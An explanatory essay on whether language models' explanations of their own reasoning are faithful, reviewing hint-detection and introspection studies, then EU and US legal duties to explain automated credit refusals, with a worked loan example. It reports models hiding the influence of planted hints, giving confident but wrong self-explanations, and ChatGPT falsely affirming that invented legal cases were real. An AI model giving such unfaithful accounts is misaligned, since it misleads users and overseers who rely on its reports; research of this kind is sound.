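*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model when another model can use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. A model can follow a hint and still earn the reward if its reasoning shows that the hint mattered. This training improved the detection of hints by 35 points on a score that penalises both missed hints and false alarms. Predictions on more general follow-up questions became only 2 points more accurate, and the training did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Success with planted hints is therefore weak evidence about explanations of ordinary answers.

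*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar reward to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. One of its examples is a chatbot that claims to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy would be foolish, but the claim, if true, would be an excellent explanation, because anyone could use it to predict when the chatbot would refuse too much or too little.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected examples from ordinary conversations instead of planting hints. In one, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code:

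randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

For the inputs 10 and 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an automated investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had caused the mistake, and finding such a cause cost about one or two dollars.

The team used many of these experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

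Users would normally ask a model to explain its behaviour in its own words, but training models to do this worked less well. The explanations helped weak AI readers predict the model's behaviour, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

If a chatbot's explanation of itself draws on its internal states, it should be better than an explanation from an outside model that has seen the same evidence. Tests of this have given conflicting results. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge.

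Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained the models on data about their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

The difference may arise because Karvonen and colleagues' outside models were trained on the habits of the model they were explaining, while Mayne and colleagues' were not. A model might therefore explain itself better than an outside model without that training simply because it already has those habits, even if it has no access to its internal states.

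In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their own internal features represent, how their internal activations affect one another and which words in a prompt influenced the output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. A model's access to its internal states may therefore help it answer questions about those states, but add little when it predicts behaviour that an observer can learn to predict from examples. The answers treated as correct in training came from existing interpretability tools, so a model trained this way will also learn the tools' mistakes.

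Self-descriptions could also become outdated, because further training changes a model's behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied how often the explanations used in training agreed with the model's current behaviour. When these training explanations agreed at least 70% of the time, the model's own explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither. The experiment used one small model and planted hints, so the threshold may differ in other settings.

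### Sarkar's case against calling them explanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's account of its own answer is not an explanation. When a user asks for one, the model predicts new text word by word, as it did for the answer. It does not look up the training data, weights or activations behind the first answer, so the new text has no more authority than the old one. Sarkar calls the new text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

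Users can be misled if they treat what a chatbot says about its answer as a check on that answer. New York lawyers submitted a legal brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar proposes that a chatbot, when asked for an explanation, should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, with a clear label saying that they do not explain how it produced the answer. These arguments can help users think critically. Users often need an explanation of the output anyway. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and has little use for an explanation of the language model that wrote it.

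The proposal is sensible, but "cannot" is too strong. When a chatbot writes an explanation, it computes each new word using activations from earlier in the conversation, including those that led to its answer. Information about how the answer arose can therefore reach the explanation, although ordinary training does little to make the model report it accurately. Li and colleagues' results suggest that special training can make these reports more accurate.

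Sarkar also accepts LIME, which gets its results by running the model on altered inputs, as a genuine explanation method. A chatbot's explanation has the same kind of support if someone checks it by altering the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did. A more accurate disclaimer would tell users that the explanation is an argument for the answer, and that nobody has checked whether it describes how the model reached that answer.

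### The comparison with people

A common reply to Sarkar is that human explanations aren't mechanistic either, since people explain their actions without mentioning neurons. Sarkar agrees that these explanations usually serve everyday purposes well. Zerilli used a similar comparison to defend explaining a model through its "beliefs" and aims.

The reply shows that an explanation can leave out the mechanism, but the explanation still has to be true. A pupil who says "I carried the one" is describing steps in arithmetic, not neurons. If the pupil had really estimated the total and looked up the last digit in a table, the statement would be a false description of those steps, as Claude's explanation was.

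People sometimes give false reasons that they believe, and the physicians Clancey worked with often struggled to say why their own rules were correct. But listeners can use what they know about other people to interpret these explanations. If a pupil clearly explains how to carry in addition, a teacher can infer that the pupil can probably add longer numbers, because pupils generally learn to explain the method by using it. The same inference fails for a chatbot, because it can learn the explanation from text without using the method.

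People are also held to the reasons they give. A judge who cites an offender's remorse remembers doing so, and can expect lawyers to bring up remorse in the next case. A chatbot that cites a principle in one conversation usually has no memory of it in the next, and nothing obliges it to apply the principle again.

Chatbots are easier to check than people in one respect. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question thirty times, then change one word and ask thirty more times, without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which nobody can do with a judge. A company that deploys a chatbot can therefore test the reasons it gives, whereas courts and employers often have to accept a person's stated reasons because they have no better evidence.

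## What explanation does the law give people affected by a decision?

A company can test whether a stated reason affected its model's output, but the person it turned down usually has no way to run the model. EU and US law therefore require companies to explain certain decisions. The explanation must be both understandable and true of the decision. The EU's highest court explained how these two requirements relate in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

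### The phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, known in the case as CK. An automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she could not afford it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. D&B told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but argued that anything more was a trade secret.

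An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B disclosed nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, so CK went to court again.

The information also seemed to be wrong. The score D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An explanation that implies the opposite of the actual decision is highly unfaithful.

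The second court appointed an expert, who thought D&B had to disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires.

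### Why a formula is not enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her personal data D&B used. A company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people contest certain fully automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. CK could not contest hers effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the expert's formula was perfectly faithful, it might not have given her any grounds to challenge the operator's decision.

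The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If D&B's real assessment differed from the result it sent CK, D&B has to explain the difference and how it reached the real assessment. A sensible account of how credit agencies generally judge people would not explain either, however easy it was to read.

The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether the explanation is true. She can see the personal data D&B holds about her and have mistakes corrected, but the court did not give her the formula or other people's scores to test the explanation against. If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

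The company cannot withhold all information. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed in each case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step, since credit agencies had refused to reveal how they weight data and consumers still cannot demand the weights directly.

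This arrangement makes sense because it is hard to put everything into one explanation. The person gets an account short enough to use, and someone with legal powers and access to experts can compare that account with the system. However, a person who receives a clear but false explanation may never suspect that it needs checking. CK had an unusually good clue that hers did, because her score contradicted the refusal.

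### What would have changed the result

The judgment also describes counterfactual explanations without naming them. It allows the Vienna court to find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says more cautiously that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

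Readers disagree about whether the judgment requires counterfactuals. The commentary on credit reference agencies treats information about changed data as a required part of every explanation. However, the judgment's wording is permissive, so a counterfactual seems to be acceptable but not compulsory. It is also unclear whether a counterfactual is enough by itself. "If you had earned €200 more, you would have passed" is transparent and intelligible, but it reveals only one of the facts the system used, and the judgment requires an explanation that lets the person understand which data were used. As in all such references, the CJEU left the Vienna court to apply the ruling.

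### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right at issue in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include a score passed to another company. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, reads the court's rulings as covering a credit agency's score whenever it decisively influences the other company's decision. That depends on how the company uses the score, so the right may not apply if a bank employee treats it as one consideration among several.

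Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help in such a case because it has no requirement that the decision be fully automated. As the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out, it applies when three conditions hold:

- An organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.
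- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes many systems used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

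The right under Article 86 exists only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this condition and because it covers only high-risk systems. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, maintains that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That reading would bring Article 86 close to the GDPR standard, but the text of Article 86 does not mention challenging a decision or the procedure "actually applied".

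It is hard to say when Article 86 takes effect. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

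The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027.

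The lender has another argument if the model was already in use. Under Article 111, the Act applies to companies using older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the relevant starting date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A refused applicant could reply that the legislators expressly postponed other provisions but not Article 86. The lender's position looks stronger, especially for older systems. The CJEU has not ruled on the question, however, and relying on Article 86 alone would be risky for anyone refused credit in the EU today.

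### Specific reasons in US credit law

US credit law is older and focuses on the reasons for a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they have the right to ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score.

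The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason for its decision. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so and may not substitute a more plausible reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

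Under the commentary, a notice needs much less detail about how a factor worked. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. US law thus gives the applicant a short list of true reasons, but no right to learn what change would have reversed the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023, it added that lenders cannot just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. If a lender refused someone because of their profession,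 for instance, giving "insufficient income" as the reason would probably be unacceptable.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender or applicant should confirm the status of both circulars before citing them. The Act and Regulation B impose the duty to give accurate, specific reasons, so withdrawing a circular would not remove it.

### Four explanations for one refusal

Suppose a neural network scores loan applications and automatically refuses anyone below 500 points. An applicant who owes €8,000 and moved house eight months ago gets 490. The lender considers sending one of four explanations:

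1. *General facts:* "People with large debts are more likely to miss repayments."
2. *Attribution scores:* compared with the average applicant, who scores 508, debts took away 12 points, time at the address took away 8 and income added 2.
3. *A counterfactual:* "If you had owed €5,000, we would have approved the loan."
4. *A circuit diagram* of the parts of the network that produced the score.

The table gives the likely result if the applicant received only that explanation, under each rule in turn. It assumes that Article 86 applies.

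| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Attribution scores | Probably passes if accurate and in plain words | Probably passes if the lender adds the system's role | Probably passes if accurate |
| Counterfactual | Undecided | Undecided | Probably fails |
| Circuit diagram | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

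The general statement about debt is true and easy to understand, but it would still be true if the network had ignored the applicant's debts. It doesn't describe the procedure applied to the applicant or give the specific reasons for this refusal. It could still usefully supplement an explanation that did.

Attribution scores come closest to what all these rules require, if the lender translates them into words such as "the amount you owe" and "your time at this address". The lender should use interventional scores, because observational scores can give weight to an input that the model doesn't use. In the EU, naming such an input would misstate which data the lender used, and in the US it would cite a factor the lender never scored.

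Accuracy is a particular concern for this applicant because they are close to the cut-off, where a surrogate's fidelity can be much lower than its average. No rule specifies how closely an approximation must match the model, and courts have not settled the question.

The reasons also depend on the comparison group. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who just passed average 501 points and tend to have large debts. Compared with them, the applicant might lose 4 points for debts and 9 for time at the address, and still gain 2 for income. Both comparisons correctly account for the score of 490, but they rank the two main reasons in opposite order. The lender can name both reasons here, but with twenty factors and room for only four, the choice of group could determine which reasons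 the applicant is given.

The lender can check the counterfactual exactly by running the network again with debts of €5,000. But the counterfactual leaves out time at the address, which was a principal reason for the decision, so it probably breaks the US rule. It could satisfy the GDPR if courts accept one changed fact as an adequate account of the procedure. Whether it satisfies Article 86 of the AI Act depends on what counts as the "main elements" of a decision, a phrase the CJEU has yet to interpret.

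The circuit diagram has the same problem as CK's formula. An applicant could not use it to contest the refusal, and it would not help identify the principal reasons. It could help a data protection authority or a court-appointed expert check what the lender had told the applicant, though the expert would also have to test the diagram.

The lender could combine them and write: "Our automated system refused your application, and no employee reviewed it. The system used your income, your debts and your time at your current address. The main reasons were the amount you owe and your time at this address. If you had owed €5,000 and everything else had been the same, the system would have approved the loan." This would probably satisfy all three rules if the lender had tested each statement on the network that made the decision.
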